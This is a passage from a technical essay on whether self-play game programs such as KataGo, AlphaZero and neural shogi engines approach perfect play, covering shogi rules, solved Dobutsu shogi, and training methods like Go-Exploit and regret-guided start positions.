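The first game is better evidence about Shin's play than about KataGo's. Shin lost from a starting position that was almost certainly winning, and so must have made at least one mistake that changed the result. The second game was close too. Shin said afterwards that the opening had gone to plan but that defeat had seemed likely at one point in the middle of the game. If KataGo did have a winning position then, it must have made a mistake later, but establishing this would take a detailed analysis of the game.

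The match does test how well KataGo can recover from a bad start by making the game difficult for a human. KataGo had overwhelmed other professionals who received two stones, and people in the Go world had thought that even one win would be a good result for Shin.

Shin tried to give KataGo as few chances as possible. In the second game, Shin chose the Flying Dagger, a long, complicated opening that settles a large part of the board early. KataGo's developers had already added variations of this opening to its training, so it was an unlikely place to look for a weakness. In the third game, Shin avoided big fights and concentrated on securing territory.

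Shin's two wins did not require KataGo to make a mistake. In Pelrine's nine-stone game, by contrast, the program received the handicap and began with an enormous lead, so it must have made a mistake to lose.

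## What is known about shogi programs?

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi, but researchers have tested shogi programs far less thoroughly than programs for the other two games. Most of the evidence is about measured playing strength. Shogi has no equivalent of the chess tablebases, and nobody seems to have published a trained attack on a neural shogi program like the attacks that beat KataGo.

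### Captured pieces return to the board

Shogi is played on a 9×9 board, and each side starts with 20 pieces. A captured piece changes sides, and its new owner can later use a turn to drop it on almost any empty square. These drops add to the number of legal moves, which *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) puts at about 80 to 120 per position, compared with roughly 30 in chess.

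Shogi has no endgame tablebases because drops keep all 40 pieces in the game until the end. In chess, a captured piece never comes back, so researchers can solve positions with three pieces, use those results to solve positions with four, and so on. Shogi has no small endings to start from. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) notes, in its discussion of solving shogi exactly, that the effective number of positions doesn't fall as play goes on.

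Drops may also affect the gap between a champion and an expert. A Nim champion can rule out most positions for good by removing the right heap, and captures in chess have a similar effect. Few changes in shogi are permanent. A promoted piece loses its promotion when captured, and an advanced pawn can be back where it began after two captures and two drops. A champion could still avoid many positions through its choice of moves, but it can't rely on the game getting simpler.

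### Kings that cross the board

A player wins at shogi by checkmating the enemy king. Most pieces move forwards more easily than backwards, so a king that reaches the farthest three rows, behind the enemy pieces, is very hard to mate. If both kings get there, the game may never end by checkmate, and the players count material instead. Each rook or bishop is worth five points and every other piece except the king is worth one, for a total of 54. Under the traditional rule, a player with fewer than 24 points loses, and otherwise the game is a draw.

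Computer shogi tournaments commonly let a player declare a win if their king is not in check and is in the far three rows with at least ten of their other pieces. The player who moved first also needs 28 points, and the other player needs 27, counting only their pieces in those rows and the captured pieces they can drop.

These rules change which moves are good. A pawn that doesn't help attack the king may provide the last point a player needs, and a safe square for the king may matter more than a strong attack. A network trained on few positions where these rules matter could easily misevaluate them.

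### AlphaZero's match against Elmo

In the match reported in *Science* in 2018, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its shogi games against the conventional program Elmo, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 Elo points. DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero first overtook Elmo after two hours of training. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero searched 40,000 positions per second and Elmo searched 35 million, almost 900 times as many.

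The result shows that one design could learn chess, shogi and Go, as *Learning to Play* (2026) concludes. It is much weaker evidence about perfect play. AlphaZero lost games with both colours in the shorter 2017 match, so it wasn't a champion under those conditions, as explained earlier. Neither match tested whether it was an expert, because nobody knows the correct moves in most of the positions that came up.

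### AobaZero and dlshogi

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders had to rebuild it before they could study it. The most direct attempt is AobaZero, an open-source project led by Kunihito Hoki, who in 2005 wrote Bonanza, the program that brought machine learning into computer shogi. In *DeepMind's large-scale experiment on shogi artificial intelligence*, Hoki (2024) reports that the project generated about 10,000 self-play games a day on graphics processors costing around 150,000 yen each, and that AobaZero reached a strength comparable to AlphaZero's.

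Many programs are now much stronger. A University of Tokyo server for shogi programs rated a version of AobaZero at 3,416 in July 2026. That version's name suggests a limit of 800 simulations per move, so the rating may understate AobaZero's strength. In June, University of Tokyo ratings put a test version of Suisho, a leading conventional program, at 4,319. Given this gap, the Elo formula predicts that AobaZero would score about one point in 180 games against Suisho.

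The dlshogi program, developed by Tadao Yamaoka, also combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. According to the author note in Yamaoka and Kano's 2021 handbook on shogi programming, a program from the dlshogi team won the first two Denryu-sen, an online championship for shogi programs, and dlshogi itself was runner-up in the second.

*将棋AIの進化と最前線* ("The evolution and forefront of shogi AI"), a talk by the developers Shiba and Noda, describes neural programs like dlshogi as searching slowly but evaluating positions accurately, and conventional programs as searching faster but evaluating less accurately. They add that neural programs have a reputation for being strong in the opening, and conventional ones in the endgame. This reputation isn't a measured error rate, but it fits Leela's trouble with forced mates in chess.

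The two types are also becoming less independent. Shiba and Noda explain that developers now train conventional programs on positions relabelled with a neural program's estimates. An error in those estimates could therefore pass to the conventional program, and a match between the two programs might not reveal it.

The same talk mentions an old guess that the "god of shogi", a perfect player, would have a rating of 5,000. The guess dates from when programs were about as strong as human professionals. 5,000 was never a real upper limit, and a program could pass it without being a champion.

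### Why shogi programs add a mate solver

A shogi game often ends in a race to checkmate, and missing a forced mate can lose the game at once. In the undergraduate thesis *虱潰し探索により詰将棋を解くプログラム* ("A program that solves mating problems by exhaustive search"), Tamaki (2017) notes that many shogi programs therefore run a separate mate solver in the endgame, alongside their usual method of choosing moves. This practice is older than neural shogi programs, but dlshogi, a neural program, also includes a mate solver.

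In a mating problem, or tsume-shogi, every move by the attacker must be a check. This leaves few attacking moves to examine at each turn, although the solution can be long. The longest well-known problem, Microcosmos, takes 1,525 moves.

Solvers usually guide their search with two counts. *Application of df-pn Algorithm to a Program to Solve Tsume-shogi Problems* describes the proof number as roughly the number of ways the king can escape, and the disproof number as roughly the number of checks the attacker has. To prove a mate, the attacker needs one check that works against every reply.

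Suppose the attacker has two checks. The first allows three replies and the second allows one, so their proof numbers are 3 and 1, and the solver explores the second. If the single reply leads to a position where the king has four ways out of every check, the second check's proof number rises to 4 and the solver switches to the first. The program described in the paper used this method and was the first to solve all the known problems of 300 moves or more.

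This search ignores how good a move looks, whereas Monte Carlo tree search is guided by networks that favour good-looking moves. Composed problems are full of moves that look bad. Tamaki mentions sacrifices of the strongest pieces, and moves where the player chooses not to promote a rook, bishop or pawn. That choice is almost always pointless in ordinary play, because these pieces lose nothing by promoting. It can matter because the rules forbid giving checkmate by dropping a pawn, and leaving a piece unpromoted may give the king an escape, so that the drop isn't checkmate and is legal. A network trained on ordinary games is unlikely to give such a move a high prior.

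Mate solvers also work on positions from real games. *Enhancement of Df-pn with Fixed-depth Search at Frontier Nodes* describes a version of the df-pn solver that first searches a few moves ahead from each new position. It found mates in game positions in about a third of the time the standard version needed.

A solver makes it harder to judge what a network has learned, because the two together may finish a game perfectly even if the network misjudges every mate. Finding a mate proves that the position is won, but the solver's proof that there is no mate does not rule out a win for the attacker that begins with a quiet move.

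### Entering kings and unpopular openings

I know of no published test of neural shogi programs on entering-king positions. The programs may be weaker there because these games tend to be long. AlphaZero's training counted overlong games as draws, so it probably mislabelled more won positions here than elsewhere.

The match against Elmo is also a poor test of how well AlphaZero plays entering-king positions. Some shogi observers objected at the time that Elmo's setting for the entering-king rule may have been inappropriate, though this doesn't show that AlphaZero played those positions badly.

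Another likely gap is in openings that programs rate poorly. In *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響* ("How the evolution of shogi AI affected opening choice in official games"), Kosaku studied professional games from 2011 to 2022. Professionals copied some strategies from programs but kept playing ranging-rook openings, where the rook moves sideways early in the game, even though programs give these openings low ratings. An agent that also rates them poorly will seldom choose them in self-play, so it will get less practice in the positions that follow.

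MagicMotion widened the range of starting positions for *MagicShogi*, which learns from ordinary games and several kinds of handicap game at once. It adjusts the strength of one side so that each side wins about half the time. In a handicap game, one player starts with some pieces missing, and those pieces never enter play. No legal game from the standard start can reach such a position, so an expert need not play handicap games well.

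### The trap that beat AWAKE

In April 2015 the professional Chikara Akutsu beat the program AWAKE in 21 moves with a trap that an amateur had used against it at a public event earlier that year. Akutsu left an opening for AWAKE to drop a bishop deep in his territory, where the piece could not escape. AWAKE dropped the bishop there, and its developer resigned the game before Akutsu could capture it.

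Akutsu could prepare because the match rules let the professionals practise against the programs beforehand and didn't let the developers change the programs afterwards. The attackers that beat KataGo had a similar advantage.

The bishop drop is strong evidence that AWAKE wasn't an expert, although this depends on human judgement of the position. The defeat doesn't strictly prove that AWAKE wasn't a champion, because it moved second, and even a perfect player could lose that game if shogi is a win for the first player.

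The AWAKE game shows that a player could reach a strong shogi program's mistake from the normal starting position, and that someone who knew about the mistake could repeat it. AWAKE predates AlphaZero-style training and used a conventional search, so the game provides no evidence about the weaknesses of self-play agents.

### Dobutsu shogi

Dobutsu shogi ("animal shogi") is a children's version of shogi that has drops and has been solved exactly. The professional player Madoka Kitao invented it in 2008. Each side has a lion, a giraffe, an elephant and a chick on a board of three columns and four rows. A player wins by capturing the enemy lion, or by moving their own lion to the far row if it is not captured on the next move. A position that occurs three times is a draw.

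In *An Analysis of a Board Game "Doubutsu Shogi"*, Tanaka (2009) strongly solved the game by listing the positions reachable from the start and working backwards from finished games. There are 246,803,167 of them, counting mirror images once. The whole calculation took about six hours on one computer. More than half the positions are already decided, because the player to move can capture the lion or has lost to a lion on the far row. The rest have these values for the player to move:

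| Value | Positions |
|---|---|
| Win | 56,474,473 |
| Draw | 2,682,700 |
| Loss | 40,328,395 |

The second player can force a win from the starting position in 78 moves. The first player therefore meets the definition of a champion with any moves at all, but the second player must play well enough to win. If the game opens with an exchange of chicks, the first player can choose a line in which the second player has only one winning move on each of ten turns in a row, starting with the recapture.

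Another line shows why keeping the value isn't always enough to win. The first player moves the giraffe forward, the second player does the same, and the first player moves the giraffe back. The second player can now retreat as well, which restores the starting position. Retreating keeps the second player's theoretical win, so it is optimal by the value-keeping standard, but a player who retreated every time would only draw.

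Tanaka also found positions that would make a good test of an expert. Dropping a chick on the far row is usually a poor move, since a chick only moves forwards and would be stuck there. But in 68 positions it is the only move that keeps a win or a draw. Banning the drop would change the value of 4,301 positions, but the second player would still win from the starting position in 78 moves. A random sample of 10,000 won or drawn positions would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the 68, so an agent could score very well on it and still miss the drop in those positions.

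In *どうぶつしょうぎを用いたAlphaZeroの手法の調査* ("A survey of AlphaZero's method using Dobutsu shogi"), Nakayashiki and Kaneko (2019) trained networks of several sizes with AlphaZero's method and compared their evaluations with the exact values from this solution. They also trained networks directly on those values. Larger networks did better when trained on the exact values, but not always when trained by self-play. The search also behaved very differently under different settings.

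The larger networks had the capacity to represent the game more accurately, so self-play must have failed to use all of it, at least with the amount of training they received. Neumann and Gros saw something similar in checkers and Oware, where larger agents eventually became weaker.

Self-play can do better in other small games. In *AlphaZero toward Theoretical Values and Optimal Plays of Perfect Information Games*, Hsueh (2022) reports that AlphaZero's training converged to optimal play under various settings in games small enough to check. Hsueh also says few people had studied whether AlphaZero could do this.

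Few larger shogi variants have been solved. In *ごろごろどうぶつしょうぎの解析* ("An analysis of Gorogoro Dobutsu shogi"), Tamai notes that another children's version is a draw with perfect play, but that Gorogoro Dobutsu shogi, with 16 pieces on a 5×6 board, was still unsolved.

### Tests that would fill the gap

The evidence on full-sized shogi is thin. It consists of match results, ratings, developers' impressions and a trap that beat an older kind of program. By contrast, in chess, Haque and colleagues checked Leela's moves in more than 20 million positions with known values. In Go, researchers trained programs to find KataGo's mistakes and played thousands of games against it.

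The most useful next test would be to give AobaZero or dlshogi a large set of forced mates at different search budgets, with the mate solver switched off. *Explore 5 million Shogi mate situations in SFEN format* (shogishack, 2025) describes a public-domain collection of five million such positions, which the developer of the conventional program YaneuraOu released in 2020.

Scoring would need care because a program can miss a mate and still play a winning move. In one of Tanaka's Dobutsu positions, the longest forced mate takes 23 moves, but a player who doesn't insist on a threat every move can win in seven. A tester could avoid this problem by choosing positions where the attacker will be mated after any move that doesn't start the forced mate. A mate solver can confirm that all those other moves lose.

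Dobutsu shogi would allow a complete test of whether an agent is an expert or a champion. A program could test for an expert by checking the agent's move in all 59 million won or drawn positions. To test for a champion, it would let the agent move second and try every move by the first player, also checking that the agent doesn't allow a draw by repetition. *Pgx* (2023), a set of fast game simulators for reinforcement learning, already includes the game, though a tester would have to check that its rules match Tanaka's.

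Neither test covers entering kings on the full board, where no oracle exists, but the consistency checks that Fluri and colleagues used on Leela could help. Every shogi piece moves the same way to the left as to the right, so a program should give an entering-king position and its mirror image the same value.

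## Can training be changed so that an agent learns every position?

AlphaZero began every training game from the standard starting position, so it got little practice in positions that its own good play avoided. An obvious remedy is to start some games from other positions. A program can easily set up any position in a board game, but choosing which ones to use is hard.

### Go-Exploit

Trudeau and Michael Bowling designed a method called Go-Exploit that chooses start positions from an archive. At first the archive contains only the standard start. Each training game begins from the standard start with probability λ, and otherwise from an archive entry chosen uniformly at random. The agent then plays as AlphaZero would, choosing its first few moves partly at random. Afterwards, the program adds the game's positions to the archive. The archive can hold several copies of the same position,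 so common positions are still more likely starts than rare ones.

Another version fills the archive with positions that the search examined, whether or not they occurred in play. A training game can then start after a move that the agent considered and rejected.

Games that start in the middle are also shorter, so the same number of training positions comes with more independent results. For example, a round of training that needs 4,000 new positions can get them from 100 games of 40 moves or from 200 games of 20 moves. The shorter games give twice as many results, so a single blunder spoils a smaller share of the data.

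Trudeau compared AlphaZero with four versions of Go-Exploit, training each one 30 times:

| | Connect Four, AlphaZero | Connect Four, Go-Exploit | 9×9 Go, AlphaZero | 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games finished per training step | 147 | More than 323 | 75 | More than 147 |
| Value error, positions in games | 0.196 | 0.151 to 0.170 | 0.293 | 0.214 to 0.241 |
| Value error, positions in searches | 0.161 | 0.108 to 0.136 | 0.244 | 0.165 to 0.179 |

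The value error is the average squared difference between the network's estimate for a position and the result of play from it. All the test games began from the standard starting position, where AlphaZero had trained more, but Go-Exploit predicted their results better.

Go-Exploit also won more games than AlphaZero. At the end of training, its four versions scored 59% to 64% against AlphaZero in Connect Four and 64% to 67% in 9×9 Go. A third of the way through training, they had scored 75% to 80% in Go. With other settings, AlphaZero could eventually match Go-Exploit's win rate against a reference program in Connect Four, but it took longer. Go-Exploit therefore seems mainly to speed up learning.

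None of this shows that Go-Exploit's agents were closer to being experts. The value error compares an agent's estimates with its own results rather than with theoretical values. In Connect Four, a solver could test this by checking the agents' moves in positions from across the whole game.

### Choosing positions by past error

Go-Exploit's archive gives a position that the agent has mastered the same chance as one that it misplays. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, prefer positions where the agent's expectations turned out to be wrong. They define the regret of the position at turn t as

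R(sₜ) = (1 / (T − t)) Σ (V(sᵢ) − z)²,

where the sum runs from turn t to the last turn T. V(sᵢ) is the search's value for the move the agent chose at turn i, and z is the game's result. Suppose the agent rated its moves at 0.5 from some position to the end of the game and then lost. Each term is (0.5 + 1)², so the regret is about 2.25.

After each game, an extra part of the network ranks the positions from the game and its searches by their likely regret. The program considers the top-ranked position for a small buffer, which holds 100 positions in the main experiments. When the buffer is full, a new position replaces the one with the lowest regret only if its own regret is higher.

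Half the training games start from a position in this buffer. The chance of picking a position is proportional to its regret to the tenth power, so a position with twice the regret of another is 1,024 times as likely to be picked. After each replay, the program averages the position's old regret with the new one, so it gradually stops picking positions that the agent learns to judge correctly.

Tsai and colleagues tested the method in three games. The table gives Elo ratings relative to AlphaZero, and win rates against an outside program for each game:

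| | Go-Exploit, Elo | Regret method, Elo | AlphaZero, wins | Go-Exploit, wins | Regret method, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | −20 | +76 | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| 10×10 Othello | +20 | +70 | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| 11×11 Hex | −38 | +84 | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

The regret method came first on both measures in every game. Go-Exploit had a lower rating than AlphaZero in Go and Hex but won more games against the outside programs. The ratings came from matches against an earlier version of AlphaZero, so this may be another case where the rating depends on the choice of opponents.

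The regret method also improved an agent that was already strong. Tsai and colleagues took a 9×9 Go network that won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of similar size, and trained it further in three ways. Its win rate was 70.2% after ordinary AlphaZero training and 69.2% after Go-Exploit, so neither made a clear difference. After training with the regret method, it was 78.2%. This makes sense, because a strong agent plays most positions well, so positions picked at random from an archive are seldom ones it plays badly.

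Regret fell while positions were in the buffer, from an average of 0.655 to 0.296 in Go. Some of this fall would have happened without learning, because a position often enters the buffer after one game that went unusually badly.

A more serious limitation is that regret measures surprise. If the agent misses the same win every time and predicts a loss, the position has zero regret and never enters the buffer. The method can therefore overlook a consistent mistake, the kind that most clearly separates a champion from an expert. KataGo's loops are different. KataGo predicted a win until just before the capture, so those positions would have had high regret, but ordinary self-play rarely produced them.

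*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a similar idea in a chess program that trained for two and a half days on eight GPUs. About half of its games began with up to eight random moves. The other half began from archived positions where the search had found a few plausible moves and the agent had not yet tried them all. The program picked 30% of these positions uniformly at random and otherwise favored those where the search had greatly changed the network's value estimate.

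Unlike regret, this measure doesn't depend on how the game ended, but it still misses mistakes that the network and the search share. The archive also leaves out positions that are already decided. If these are identified using the program's own estimates, the archive will also leave out positions wrongly evaluated as won. The finished program played well, with a rating of about 3,250 at its largest search budget, but Braun didn't measure how much the archive contributed.

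### What the theory guarantees

The theory behind these methods is older than AlphaZero. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, explain why an agent that trains only from its usual starting point can get stuck. Improving its play in a rarely visited position hardly changes its average result, even if the agent can't reach optimal play without that improvement.

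In one of their examples, an agent moves between two states and initially spends 20% of its time in the second. As it learns to stay in the first, that share falls as low as one in ten million. The agent then learns almost nothing about the second state, and its progress stalls. The Nim blind spot at [1, 3, 5, 5, 9] probably arose in a similar way.

Kakade and Langford suggest training from a wider set of starting points, and prove a limit on how far the resulting agent can be from optimal. Let D be the distribution of starting positions in real games and μ the distribution in training. Let π be the agent's way of choosing moves and π* an optimal one. Then

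η_D(π*) − η_D(π) ≤ ε / (1 − γ)² × maxₛ [d*(s) / μ(s)].

The left side is the agent's shortfall, the average result of optimal play minus the agent's average result. On the right, ε is an upper limit on how much the agent could still gain, on average over the positions its training games visit, by switching to the best move. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term d*(s) is the share of an optimal player's visits that go to position s, with later visits also counting for less, and μ(s) is the share of training games that start there.

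The shortfall is at most the average improvement still available, multiplied by a factor that grows with game length and by the worst mismatch between how often an optimal player visits a position and how often training starts there. If a position makes up 1% of an optimal player's visits but only one in a million training starts, its mismatch is 10,000. Starting one training game in 1,000 from that position reduces the mismatch to 10. If training never starts from some position that an optimal player visits, this form of the bound guarantees nothing. A tighter form also counts positions that training games reach after the start.

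The theorem holds for any choice of D, so it applies to both standards. For a champion, D is the standard start, and training needs to cover only the positions that optimal play leads to. For an expert, D has to include every legal position, so training has to cover them all.

If training games start equally often from each of the N positions, the mismatch is at most N. That limit is 3,840 on the five-heap Nim board but about 10⁴⁴ in chess, where the guarantee would be useless. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing starting positions using knowledge of which positions an optimal player tends to reach, but nobody has that knowledge for most of chess.

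The theorem also assumes a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. A board game meets this assumption only if the opponent's strategy is fixed, but in self-play the opponent changes as the agent learns. The bound is therefore a good argument for varied starting positions, but it doesn't guarantee that self-play will produce a champion or an expert.

### KataGo's chosen positions

KataGo has long varied its training games. Trudeau describes how it samples the first few moves from its policy network and sometimes returns to an earlier position to try a different move. When Trudeau added these techniques to AlphaZero in Connect Four, they helped a little, but less than Go-Exploit did.

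KataGo's developers also choose some training positions by hand, including the loops and the Flying Dagger variations described earlier. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained versions, includes one trained for a few months only on 9×9 boards. Its training data included large collections of positions that the main networks had badly misjudged. This network was probably one of the strongest KataGo networks for 9×9, but it lost the ability to evaluate boards of other sizes.

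The most thorough attempt to teach KataGo about a particular position used problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider this problem the hardest Go problem ever composed. Black moves first, and the task is to find the best score for each side. The solution involves races between huge groups that one liberty can decide, and some early choices matter a hundred moves later. Before this attempt, Go programs, including KataGo, missed many of the key moves.

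In 2019 KataGo's creator, David Wu, trained its strongest network on the problem for a week, as Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes. The training games started from three sources:

| Starting position | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 30% |
| The problem itself | About 12% |
| Variations of the problem | About 58% |

The variations came mostly from earlier human analysis. According to the problem's website, Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019), there were more than 18,000 of these positions. The number of variations grows rapidly with depth, so picking them evenly would have started nearly all these games close to the end. Wu instead weighted them so that a game was about equally likely to start at each move number.

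KataGo trained without information about which moves people thought best. The training program kept adjusting komi to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, so that a single point could decide the game.

KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found, one of the strangest only in the last few days of training. It also suggested three new moves in the main line. In the best human solution, Black wins by three points, but KataGo estimated that White would win by one or two with the new moves. In some variations its estimates were still far off, and in others it needed tens of thousands of simulations to find what seemed to be the right move.

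The week of training used 28 graphics processors. KataGo's previous training run, which started from random play and reached the level of the best open-source programs, took 19 days on at most 28 processors. Learning this one problem took more than a third as much computing as learning Go from scratch. The training also relied on years of human analysis for its starting positions. Jane Street lists as an open question whether KataGo could have learned as much by starting only from the problem itself.

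A volunteer with the username Friday9i later continued the work, training a new network for 11 months and announcing the result in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*. According to the website Igo Hatsuyôron 120, the network found a main line of 205 moves in less than four months and didn't change it in the next seven. White wins this line by one point, or by two under a different assumption about how the position arose.

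The website calls the problem "potentially" solved and warns that everyone may have overlooked a crucial move. The caution is reasonable, because self-play could settle on a wrong answer. Training on other lines of the problem resumed in 2024, and according to Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026), new variations continued to emerge.

### Networks that help to prove results

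A proof that one side wins must include a reply to every legal move by the other side, even a terrible one. Suppose the losing side has 20 legal moves on each of three turns. The proof must then cover 20³, or 8,000, combinations. If strong players would consider only three moves each turn, their games would cover only 27 of these.

A network trained by self-play has therefore had little practice in most of the positions a proof must cover. Self-play also gives the network the wrong goal for this purpose, because AlphaZero's value network treats two certain wins as equally good even if one takes far more work to prove. In 2022, Wu, Shih and colleagues trained a network to estimate how much work a proof would take (*AlphaZero-based Proof Cost Network to Aid Game Solving*). It solved more problems than AlphaZero's networks did in their tests on Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, and on Killall-Go.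 In Killall-Go, Black tries to capture every white stone, and White wins by keeping any group alive.

Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023), in *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning*, went further and retrained this kind of network during the proof. In their system, a manager keeps the upper part of the proof and passes positions that look solvable to workers, which try to prove them. Meanwhile, a trainer plays self-play games from positions that the manager has recently selected, and sends out an updated network about every two minutes.

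They tested the system on 16 openings of 7×7 Killall-Go. One version of the trainer used positions that the manager had already solved, another started games from the positions it was currently examining, and a third did both:

| Network | Positions examined | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 62.1 billion | 284 hours |
| Retrained on solved positions | 30.1 billion | 149 hours |
| Retrained from current positions | 13.5 billion | 67 hours |
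| Both | 14.3 billion | 71 hours |

All four systems used nine graphics processors. Retraining gave little or no benefit on the easiest openings, because the proof finished before the network had improved much, but it could save more than a day on harder ones. In one position, the original network gave one white move a probability of 41.6% and another 13.3%. The system with the fixed network spent 91% of its effort in that position on the first move. The retrained network soon favoured the second, which was much easier to prove, and this cut the total number of positions examined from 1.63 billion to 136 million.

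A mistake by the network can slow the solver down, but it can't make the proof wrong. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* gives an example with a rare pattern in which a player recaptures on points left empty by captured stones. The network rated the position at 0.99 for White, but the solver proved that Black wins.

Forgetting is also harmless in this system. As the proof moves on, the network loses some accuracy on earlier positions, but the manager has already stored their results. Wu and colleagues suggest that forgetting may even help, because the network only has to be accurate on the part of the proof that the manager is working on. An expert without such a store would need to remember how to play every position at once.

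Even with this help, proofs remain limited to small games. The 16 openings are only part of 7×7 Killall-Go, and Wu and colleagues expected that solving the whole game would require new techniques. At the time, the largest board on which anyone had solved ordinary Go was 5×6.

### The cost of covering more positions

An agent can train on more kinds of positions without becoming weaker in ordinary games. Go-Exploit and the regret method both improved match results, probably because their agents still had plenty to learn from the extra positions. Broader training is more likely to weaken ordinary play when the network is too small to represent good play everywhere. Kakade and Langford warn that the best available policy for a wide range of starting positions may then perform poorly from the game's actual starting position.

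There is some evidence of this conflict in Go. KataGo's 9×9 specialist lost its skill on other board sizes, and the nine rounds of adversarial training described earlier made KataGo slightly weaker. Conversely, according to KataGo's page, a small network apparently tuned to win matches against strong programs may play badly when it is behind or in unfamiliar situations. This is an informal warning rather than a measured result. A developer who cares only about ratings would have little reason to fix the problem.

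No archive could contain more than a tiny fraction of the positions in a game as large as chess. The KataGo project describes even its opening books for 7×7 Go as "astronomically far from being exhaustive". An archive can therefore produce an expert only if practice in one position also teaches the agent to play many others. In Go, practice carried over imperfectly, and networks that trained on thousands of loops still misjudged new ones.

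Nim would be a good test of how much varied starting positions can achieve. If Zhou and Riis's agents spread their roughly 50,000 training games evenly across all positions, each position on the five-heap board would start about 13 games. On the seven-heap board, only about one position in 13 would start a game. The agent would have to generalise to the rest, which is especially hard in Nim.

A better plan might be to start training games near the end, where even a weak agent often gets the right result, and gradually move the starting positions back. Tsai and colleagues cite work by Björnsson that used this order to speed up AlphaZero-style training, especially in its early stages. In Nim, it would give the agent more reliable labels for small boards before it faced large ones. But better labels might not be enough, because Riis's one-board network failed on 20 heaps even though all its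 labels were correct.
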